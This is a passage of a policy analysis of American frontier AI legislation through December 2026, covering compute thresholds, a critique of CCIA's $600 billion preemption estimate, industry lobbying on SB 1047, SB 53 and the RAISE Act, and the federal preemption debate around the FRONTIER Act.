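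SB 53 now seems to be missing that target too. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). backslashN (2026) adds in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. So most of the models that Anthropic, one of the three leading American developers, released in the law's first year were probably not "frontier models" under the law.

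"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did pass 10^26, but Kaplan says public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. When California reviews its definitions, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Outsiders apparently couldn't do this for Claude, which undermines one of the attractions of a compute threshold.

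### Whether a company stays covered

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The definition has no time limit, so a company that has trained one frontier model stays a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller. It also covers a company that starts a large enough training run and abandons it.

This makes the law only slightly sturdier than Kaplan's figures suggest, because most of the duties concern only models above the threshold. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the safety framework applies to the developer's "frontier models", the developer must publish a report when it deploys a new one, and incident reports also concern frontier models.

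Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and a much more capable one trained with 6 × 10^25 in 2027. The company is still a frontier developer in 2027, but it could lawfully leave its best model out of its safety framework and release it without a report, while still covering the older, weaker one. Most companies would presumably apply one framework to all their models, since doing otherwise would look odd, but the law would not require it.

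A fairly small amendment would fix this. Once a company qualified as a frontier developer, its duties could extend to any of its models that scored at least as well on agreed tests as the model that brought it under the law. The company would need to run those tests, but large developers already test their models extensively.

### The example of modified organisms

Compute describes how a company made a model, and European law on genetically modified organisms shows what can happen when a definition depends on how a company made its product. A 2001 directive covers organisms with genetic material altered in ways that don't occur naturally. It exempts mutagenesis, in which breeders use chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations and then select the useful ones.

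Either method can produce oilseed rape that survives a herbicide sprayed to kill weeds. Monsanto inserted a bacterial gene to make its rape tolerate the herbicide glyphosate, so the directive applies. BASF's Clearfield rape tolerates a different herbicide because of induced mutations, so it is exempt, and the company markets it as non-GM. The main environmental worries about such crops, including heavier spraying and resistant weeds, are much the same for both.

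Companies then developed precise gene-editing tools, which can produce the same kinds of change as mutagenesis. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only older techniques with a long safety record. A plant with one chosen mutation therefore needed full approval, even though a plant with thousands of random ones needed none. In 2023 the European Commission proposed treating many edited plants like conventional ones if they had no more than 20 genetic changes, which would replace one technical cutoff with another.

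A frontier developer has similar options. It could stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations. It could have a model use more computing to answer, since the threshold counts only the computing used in training. It could also train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. This gives the small model much of the large one's ability at far less cost. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

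There is no sign that Anthropic stayed below 10^26 to avoid SB 53. The company has proposed a federal threshold of 10^25, which would be strange if it were trying to escape regulation. But a definition can fail to cover what it was meant to cover even when no one is trying to evade it. BASF had good commercial reasons to use mutagenesis, as Anthropic does to train efficiently.

Canada avoids the problem with crops by regulating plants with novel traits, whatever method the breeder used. Its regulators assessed herbicide-tolerant canola produced by mutation as well as by gene transfer. The equivalent for AI is a threshold based on capability, which shares the Canadian rule's drawback that someone has to judge what counts. Before training begins, a developer can calculate how much compute it will use but can't be sure what the model will be able to do.

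Developers are now discussing a compromise. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Efficiency gains don't weaken a loss limit the way they weaken a limit on computing, because loss measures what the training achieved. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A legal threshold based on loss alone would miss any dangerous skills a model gained at that stage.

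### Revenue and spending tests

Efficiency gains are less of a problem for entity-based rules, the remedy favored in the Carnegie paper, because leading developers tend to spend the savings on more research. A developer that spends $5 billion a year on AI would be above a $1 billion threshold however little compute its latest model needed.

SB 53's revenue test works differently, because it only reduces the number of companies with heavy duties. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a committee added the test, originally set at $100 million a year, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The final law raised it to $500 million. Revenue is easy to verify but is a poor measure of risk. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory started by one of OpenAI's founders, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product to sell. If it trained a frontier model, SB 53 would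 treat it as a small developer. A test based on research spending would be more likely to cover it.

A compute threshold can also be too broad. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic and that classed models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The cost of computing gives his prediction some support. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and computing tends to get cheaper. A bill with only a compute threshold would have this problem, which the plan Anthropic published in June avoids by adding revenue and spending tests.

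Company tests can do little about developers who reproduce frontier capabilities cheaply. If the second row of the erosion table is right, a year from now a company could train a model with today's frontier capabilities for about $23 million, and a spending test aimed at the largest companies would not cover it. A company test is the better choice if the aim is to regulate the leading developers because they reach new dangers first and know most about them. But controlling a particular capability wherever it appears requires a rule about that capability, and probably help from general law on misuse.

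In April 2025, Arnold and Bernardo preferred compute thresholds to company tests, but stressed that this was their view "at present". Their argument depended on compute being clear, verifiable and closely related to capability. Kaplan's disclosure is a good reason to reconsider it, because compute now looks less verifiable and less closely related to capability than it did then.

### Who can change the definition

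Arnold and Bernardo called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and predicted that legislators would leave it out. California legislators partly did so in SB 53. An early version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the amendments, legislators removed that power and told the Department of Technology to recommend changes every year.

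The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. A California bill that passes in the autumn normally takes effect the following January, so a new definition would probably not apply until 2028. If the number of operations needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when SB 53 took effect would need about 2.8 × 10^24 by then. The EU AI Act is more flexible because the European Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation, and can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

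Legislators had understandable reasons for keeping the decision themselves. An agency with full discretion might extend a law about catastrophes to ordinary chatbots, or change the rules without warning while a company is training a model. Arnold and Bernardo suggest limiting the agency's discretion with a purpose clause, for example one that allows updates only to cover the most advanced models in at least one field or models that materially increase a named risk. Reviews would follow a fixed schedule, and companies would get notice and a chance to comment. That seems a reasonable compromise, and some supporters of narrow regulation want much the same result. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that the value of SB 53 will depend partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

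Federal legislation could repeat the problem. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### CCIA's $600 billion

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) adds $39 billion in federal savings from cheaper contractors to $561 billion in extra federal tax revenue, both over 2026 to 2035.

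CCIA bases its $39 billion figure on about $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services over ten years. It says that workers who use AI are 15% more productive and assumes that preemption would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% saving, or $39 billion. CCIA offers no evidence for the 20%, and the multiplication works only if the 20% means 20 percentage points. If 40% of contractors' staff would use AI anyway, a 20% relative increase brings that to 48%, and the saving falls to 1.2%, or about $16 billion. The calculation also assumes that contractors pass all of their savings on to the government.

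The tax estimate matters much more, because it makes up 94% of the total. CCIA takes a forecast that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and applies it to the government's GDP projection, which gives an extra $659 billion of output that year. It then assumes the Treasury collects 17.3% of the extra output each year. The revenue grows from $8 billion in 2026 to $114 billion in 2035 and adds up to $561 billion.

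The forecast comes from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. It compares an economy that adopts AI with one that has no AI, and it doesn't consider preemption or state law. CCIA labels the higher path "GDP With Federal Preemption". CCIA therefore credits preemption with everything AI is expected to add to the economy, as if state laws would otherwise eliminate that gain.

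That can't be right, since people already use AI while state laws are in force. Arnon cites a survey in which 26.4% of workers used generative AI at work in late 2024. A better estimate would multiply the $561 billion by the share of AI's gain that state laws would prevent.

| Share of AI's economic gain that state laws would prevent | Extra federal revenue from preemption, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| 100% (CCIA's implicit assumption) | $561 billion |
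| 25% | $140 billion |
| 10% | $56 billion |
| 1% | $6 billion |

Arnon also gives a very preliminary estimate that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. CCIA's figure for a single policy is 50 percent larger than that.

CCIA's earlier estimate is another reason for caution. Six months before, *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist, put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The estimate more than doubled because CCIA switched to a different GDP forecast and let the gains build up over the decade, not because it had new evidence about how state laws affect adoption.

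CCIA did choose the most cautious of four forecasts. Goldman Sachs expects a gain nearly seven times as large by 2035. If that forecast is right and state laws would prevent a tenth of the gain, preemption could still bring in around $380 billion. So the benefit might be very large or close to nothing, depending on the share of the gain that state laws would prevent, which CCIA doesn't estimate. The calculation also leaves out any harm that the state laws prevent.

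### What the state bills were about

CCIA says state legislators introduced 1,134 bills to regulate AI in 2025 and enacted 131, or about 12%. It warns that states could each pass two or three conflicting laws a year until AI adoption slows "to a crawl".

The count comes from a National Conference of State Legislatures list last updated on 10 July 2025. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law later that year, and no state had enacted a similar law by July, so the 131 enacted laws that CCIA counts appear to include none on frontier safety.

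The early cutoff also makes the total too low. CCIA counts three California AI laws in 2025, but the state had enacted more than a dozen by the end of the year. A full count would make the patchwork look bigger but would add only two frontier laws.

Many of the measures on the conference's list that year would cost a typical developer little or nothing. A North Dakota law forbids using a robot to stalk or harass someone. A New York law requires state agencies to publish information about their automated decision tools. Montana's "right to compute" act limits the government's power to restrict computing, so it is closer to deregulation. New Jersey adopted a nonbinding resolution urging AI companies to make voluntary commitments about whistleblowers.

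SB 53, the RAISE Act and a few other bills, including ones in Illinois and Michigan, dealt with frontier safety, but CCIA doesn't separate them from the rest of the bills introduced. Its figures are relevant to a business that sells hiring software in thirty states, because different definitions and notices can be a real expense, but they have almost no bearing on whether a handful of frontier developers can cope with three similar state laws.

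### What compliance costs

There doesn't seem to be a good public measurement of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs developers. One reason is that California requires a detailed economic assessment when an agency writes a regulation with an impact of more than $50 million, but not when the legislature passes a statute. The fiscal analyses that legislators receive mainly cover the state's own costs.

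Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that the California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions will cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. He also reports that 65% of small businesses worry about rising costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. Neither figure helps much in estimating the cost of a law on frontier AI, because the projection covers companies in finance, health care, employment and education, and the survey measures only worry.

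The best-known European cost estimates don't cover frontier rules either, because legislators added the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models after the estimates were published. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its proposed act would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4%, to the cost of supplying a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The same year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes new technology regulation, put the total cost to Europe at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's supporting study objected that this estimate treated far too much AI spending as high-risk and ignored precautions that companies already took.

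As a rough calculation, suppose ten frontier developers each employ 30 compliance staff at $500,000 a year and pay $5 million for an annual audit. Each would spend $20 million a year, a seventh of the cost of one training run at the threshold, and together they would spend $200 million. CCIA estimates an average loss of $60 billion a year. Even if compliance spending were ten times higher, it could not account for a loss on that scale. If frontier laws do serious economic damage, they must do so by delaying models or discouraging investment.

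### Delays and lost investment

SB 53 doesn't make a developer wait for approval, so it can delay a release only by the time it takes to prepare the required report. The clearest government interventions in American releases, which affected Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026, didn't rely on a statute about frontier AI.

Two well-known delays of AI products in Europe also came from laws that aren't specific to AI. Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023 after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions, and released it about a month later. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its AI features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. These delays count against the argument that general law leaves companies free to release products.

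Stronger evidence on lost investment and innovation comes from research on Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied about four million apps on Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that roughly a third of the available apps left the store after the regulation took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. That is a serious loss, and part of it is apps that were never built. But the regulation covers almost any business that handles personal data, including very small ones, so it is a better guide to the effects of a broad AI law like Colorado's original act than to those of SB 53.

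The effect of SB 53 would be difficult to measure in the same way. Developers usually release a model across the whole United States at once, so researchers have no group of unregulated states to compare with California. They could instead compare release dates in the United States and Europe, or ask developers for the records they already have of staff time spent on each legal duty. A legislature that wanted to know the cost of its law could require developers to report it.

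## How industry positions have shaped American legislation

California and New York each ended up with a lighter frontier AI law than the one their legislature first passed. Large AI companies had objected to the stronger version in both states. This doesn't prove that they caused the change, because each governor had to approve the bill and may have shared their doubts.

### Telling influence from luck

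Comparing a group's requests with the bill before and after it made them can show whether the group got what it wanted, but not why. The political theorist Brian Barry pointed out that a group can get what it wants either because it is powerful or because it is lucky, meaning that the people in charge already wanted the same thing.

Some matches between a lobbying request and a law are better evidence of influence than others. Suppose a legislature would drop an audit requirement 90% of the time if developers' lobbying worked, and 60% of the time if it didn't, because audits are expensive and few people can do them. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the lobbying worked should raise that estimate only to 60% after seeing the requirement dropped. A very specific clause is stronger evidence because it is less likely to appear without successful lobbying. If it would appear 30%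 of the time when lobbying worked and 3% of the time when it didn't, finding it in the statute should raise the same person's estimate from 50% to about 91%.

Industry can also influence a bill before anyone drafts it. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power includes keeping a proposal off the agenda. A legislator who expects a fight with the industry may write a mild bill from the start, and comparing drafts would then show no change.

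### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and required them to be able to shut such a model down completely. Companies that rented out computing power for training would have had to verify their customers' identities. CSIS calls the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", one of the bill's most controversial provisions.

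In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener offering its support if legislators amended the bill. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency and to have the bill punish developers mainly for harm they caused, rather than for poor precautions beforehand. In August legislators removed the agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. Wiener acknowledged that several of the amendments came from Anthropic.

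This is the clearest case of company influence on any of the state bills, because a company requested the change in writing, the bill was amended soon after, and its author acknowledged the company's influence. The change also moved the bill toward general law, which mostly imposes liability after harm. But it won only lukewarm support from one developer, Anthropic, which told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill.

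Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

That reason doesn't explain the veto very well, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and exempts companies with modest revenue from most of its duties. The more important difference is that SB 53 lacks the vetoed bill's shutdown duty and its ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

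Companies had fought those provisions, but so had several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. Newsom could easily have reached the same view without being lobbied.

### SB 53

The main alternative explanation for the content of SB 53 is that Newsom's own advisers shaped it. After vetoing SB 1047, he commissioned the California report on frontier AI. One of the report's three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the vetoed bill. The report, published in June 2025, favored more transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and outside evaluation.

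Wiener's new bill had begun that January as a measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added several of the report's ideas, including a requirement to hire an outside evaluator. Legislators then dropped that requirement from the final text, so SB 53 only makes a developer disclose whether it used an outside evaluator.

Industry opposition is a better explanation than the governor's preferences for why this idea fell and the others survived, since his advisers had recommended all of them. CSIS concludes that California and New York both show how fragile such requirements are when the industry opposes them, although it doesn't trace the change to a particular company.

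A shortage of qualified auditors may also have played a part. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws to address it, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent evaluators and registering auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). His support for these laws suggests that he did not simply dislike outside checks.

In August 2025, OpenAI made the more distinctive request that Newsom treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains a much narrower version of this idea, limited to federal standards on incident reporting. The request probably had some effect, though any state might want to spare companies from reporting the same incident twice.

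Other late changes made the law stricter. The final text lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths in an earlier version to 50. SB 53 was also the first of the state bills to name loss of control over a model as a risk, and it includes cybersecurity duties that were not in the model law Anthropic published in July 2025.

The industry was divided over the bill that passed. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, while Chamber of Progress lobbied against it.

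### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it soon afterward. Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to replace much of the act with language modeled on SB 53. The changes removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million.

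Early versions also required an independent audit and protected whistleblowers. According to CSIS, the audit requirement met "fierce opposition", and legislators removed both provisions. They also removed a clause on distilled models.

The missing whistleblower protection is hard to blame on the leading developers. CSIS describes such protection as effective and inexpensive, and Anthropic's 2025 proposal included it. Legislators may have left it out because New York's general labor law already protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. If so, they were relying on general law for part of their regulation of AI.

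The amendments also added some duties. New York adopted California's lower casualty threshold, included loss of control, and created an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although a company dictating the terms would presumably have asked for California's 15 days.

Hochul also had her own reason to copy California. About a week before she signed the act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Similar laws in two large states are less open to the complaint that every state has different rules. Developers also wanted the laws to match, so the final text could reflect lobbying, Hochul's caution or both.

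### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois's SB 315 is the best evidence that audit requirements can pass. The bill, which OpenAI endorsed, requires the outside audits that legislators dropped in California and New York.

Illinois's audit requirement may have passed because OpenAI, a leading developer, had stopped objecting to audits, or OpenAI may have stopped objecting because it expected audits to become law somewhere and preferred to help design them. The Illinois law delays the audits until 2028 and stops cities from regulating frontier models, and both provisions make it easier for developers to accept.

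Connecticut's SB 5 covers much more than frontier models. Governor Ned Lamont signed it despite CCIA's request for a veto.

Governor Lamont had opposed two earlier AI bills before he signed SB 5. In 2024 he threatened to veto a bill on high-risk AI, and the state House never voted on it. A similar bill died in 2025, again over his objections. His decision to sign SB 5 suggests that his own view of a bill counted for more than a trade association's request for a veto. Companies may still have obtained changes to SB 5 by lobbying before the final vote. A group that requests a veto has often failed to get enough of what it wanted from legislators.

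### Laws that look like company practice

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Anthropic's proposal. It found that the strictest state approaches had failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. Four measures appeared in all nine: developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them.

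| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| Outside audit | Required | Added, then removed | In an early version, then removed | Required every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Included | In an early version, then removed | Included |
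| Loss of control as a named risk | Not included | Included | Added at the end | Included |
| Casualties that make a catastrophe | "Mass casualties" | More than 50, down from 100 | More than 50, down from 100 | More than 50 |

The finding is accurate as a description, but the sample is small. Of the six state bills, three became law, two were still under discussion when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026, and one failed. The governor vetoed that bill, SB 1047, after both houses of the legislature had passed it. The evidence that strict bills fail is therefore one veto and several provisions that legislators dropped from other bills. Illinois has since passed at least one of those provisions.

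Michigan's H.B. 4668 would be another useful test of whether industry positions shape legislation. It would require outside audits and cover a model that cost as little as $5 million to train if the developer had spent $100 million on models in the previous year. CSIS thinks legislators may soften both provisions. If both become law unchanged, the pattern will look much weaker.

The resemblance between law and company practice can be read favorably, since legislators can be fairly sure that a duty is workable if several companies already perform it. Even then, making it compulsory means that companies can no longer quietly abandon it and that laggards have to catch up. This matters because, according to the campaign group ARI, all three leading developers have dropped or worked around some of their voluntary commitments.

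CSIS leans toward this reading and calls the process "coevolution". Many people took part in several of these efforts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the European code. Rishi Bommasani worked on that code and on the California report. State legislators coordinated with each other, and many campaign groups, some with the same philanthropic funders, worked on both the European and American rules. Company practice was itself partly a response to governments, which had pressed developers to sign the Seoul commitments.

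On the less favorable reading, the developers set their own terms. SB 53 lets a large developer decide what level of danger should trigger its safeguards, then penalizes it mainly for departing from its own document. Legislators dropped a provision for an auditor, who could have contradicted the company, and a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, which would have let a court decide that the company's judgment was wrong.

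Both readings are partly true, but the second better explains why provisions were dropped. If legislators had only been codifying good practice, they would have had little reason to remove outside evaluation after the governor's advisers recommended it. The second reading is weaker at explaining Illinois, the stricter definition of catastrophe and New York's short deadline. Developers seem to have had more influence over who checks their work than over whether a law passes.

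The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a drawback of writing company practice into law, because neither the developers' practices nor the laws had anticipated it. CSIS had already warned that the most widely accepted measures were a "minimum common denominator".

### A ban on state laws with nothing in exchange

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The bill put no new federal duties on developers in return. NetChoice supported the moratorium, and Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon reportedly lobbied for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against it, as did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

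On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. A compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years had just collapsed, so supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it. Even Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it. The vote still shows that very few senators would publicly defend overriding state laws without a federal replacement.

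Some Republican leaders tried again that autumn, seeking to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. That failed in early December, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the funds in a federal broadband program that were not needed for building networks (Broadband Breakfast).

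A president can't repeal a state statute by executive order. The task force has to persuade a court that the statute violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. But a state that needs the broadband money may give way without a ruling.

Lawsuits may have hastened Colorado's retreat from its act on high-risk AI, but the retreat had already begun. Legislators postponed the act in August 2025, months before the executive order. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both later sued over it, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements.

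The White House followed in March 2026 with its legislative framework, which asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the framework's urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenges. TechNet also wanted a national framework. EPIC opposed the White House's framework, and campaign groups had little reason to accept a standard that would remove state protections and add very few of its own.

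### From a ceiling to a floor

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, the 269-page draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, it would have imposed federal duties on frontier developers.

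Much of the federal text resembled California's SB 53, including the revenue test, the definition of a catastrophe and the duty to publish a safety framework. But it would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, while California allows up to $1 million per violation.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have preempted several state laws, including California's rule on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarks. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal standards, but state legislators would have lost the power to write stricter ones.

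Campaign groups immediately attacked the draft's preemption of state law. Brad Carson of ARI called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor under state law into a federal ceiling. ARI had already started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. J.B. Branch, Public Citizen's technology counsel, called the draft a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in the group's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*.

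Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a national, risk-based framework. The bill requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. According to a release from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the preemption after hearing from interested groups.

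Section 9(b) of the new bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Other clauses preserve generally applicable law, protections for children, rules for people who use AI, and the states' own purchasing rules. A negligence suit against a developer should therefore still be possible. But one company can be both developer and user. If a bank retrains a model to judge loan applications, a court might have to decide whether a state rule on that model regulates its development or its use.

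The narrower wording won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer and internet policy group, backed the bill. Nat Purser, who had worried about the June draft, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in another release on Capitol Releases. In this case, the campaign groups got the narrower preemption they had asked for seven weeks earlier.

In September, groups including Public Citizen, Encode, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for more. Their letter, which ARI (2026) published, called for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed (floor preemption). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that included floor preemption.

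The letter probably mattered less than the election. Democrats had won the House two weeks before Trahan's announcement, so she needed fewer Republican votes for the next version of the bill. She had also faced months of criticism at home over preemption. The final wording matches what the campaign groups wanted, but an incoming Democratic majority might well have asked for it anyway.

| Step | State law it would displace | New federal duties | Reaction |
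|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI regulation, for ten years | None | NetChoice in favor; Anthropic, state attorneys general and some Republican governors against |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Whatever courts strike down | None on developers | EPIC against |
| White House framework, March 2026 | State AI laws that burden development | A light national standard | CCIA and TechNet in favor; EPIC against |
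| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety frameworks, audits and fines of up to $1 million a day | ARI, Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI against preemption |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties in three areas | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports | Public Knowledge in favor |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only weaker state laws | Much the same | Similar to what campaign groups requested in September |

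### The Senate bill blocked on 29 September

In mid-September, Senate negotiators working on their own version were considering a duty of care for AI companies, a government power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The talks had stalled by 29 September, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

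Later that day Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it and report any safety or security incident within 30 days, or within 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

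Cruz objected, which was enough to stop the bill. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he thought it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also insisted that a federal law address the patchwork of state laws, and objected to legislating hastily.

These objections are more about who should have the power to regulate than about whether anyone should. Cruz was negotiating over a bill that might itself let the government block a model. His preference for judges resembles an option in Anthropic's June plan. Under that option, an agency would have to go to court before penalizing a developer. The similarity is weak evidence of influence, since court review is a standard way to limit an American agency.

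A single objection defeats a request for unanimous consent, so the episode is weak evidence of how most senators would have voted. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published an article the same day supporting mandatory national security tests before release. By Lau and colleagues' count, Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills from quick passage that month.

By the time Warner made his request, Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for mandatory federal rules, so it would also be too simple to say that the AI companies blocked the bill. Two weeks earlier, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had contrasted the industry's urgent warnings with political inaction in Washington. But on the day of the request, executives from six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which gave opponents of a statute an alternative to point to. Speaker Mike Johnson praised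 the industry's statement of principles and did not commit to any legislation. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching enormous stock market listings would really restrain themselves.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

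| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Lamont signed it in 2026 |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts S. 2630 | Still under discussion in mid-2026 |
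| Great American AI Act | Sponsors reworked its provisions on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; Trahan had not released the full text of the floor version by 29 November |
| Warner's Senate bill | Cruz blocked it in September 2026; Warner says he will keep pushing |
| Cruz–Klobuchar bill | Talks stalled in September 2026 without a bipartisan agreement |

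### Which government should regulate

OpenAI had already argued in 2024, when it opposed California's SB 1047, that frontier safety was a federal matter. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so the practical choice was between California's rules and none. Under the moratorium, the choice for the whole country was likewise between state rules and none.

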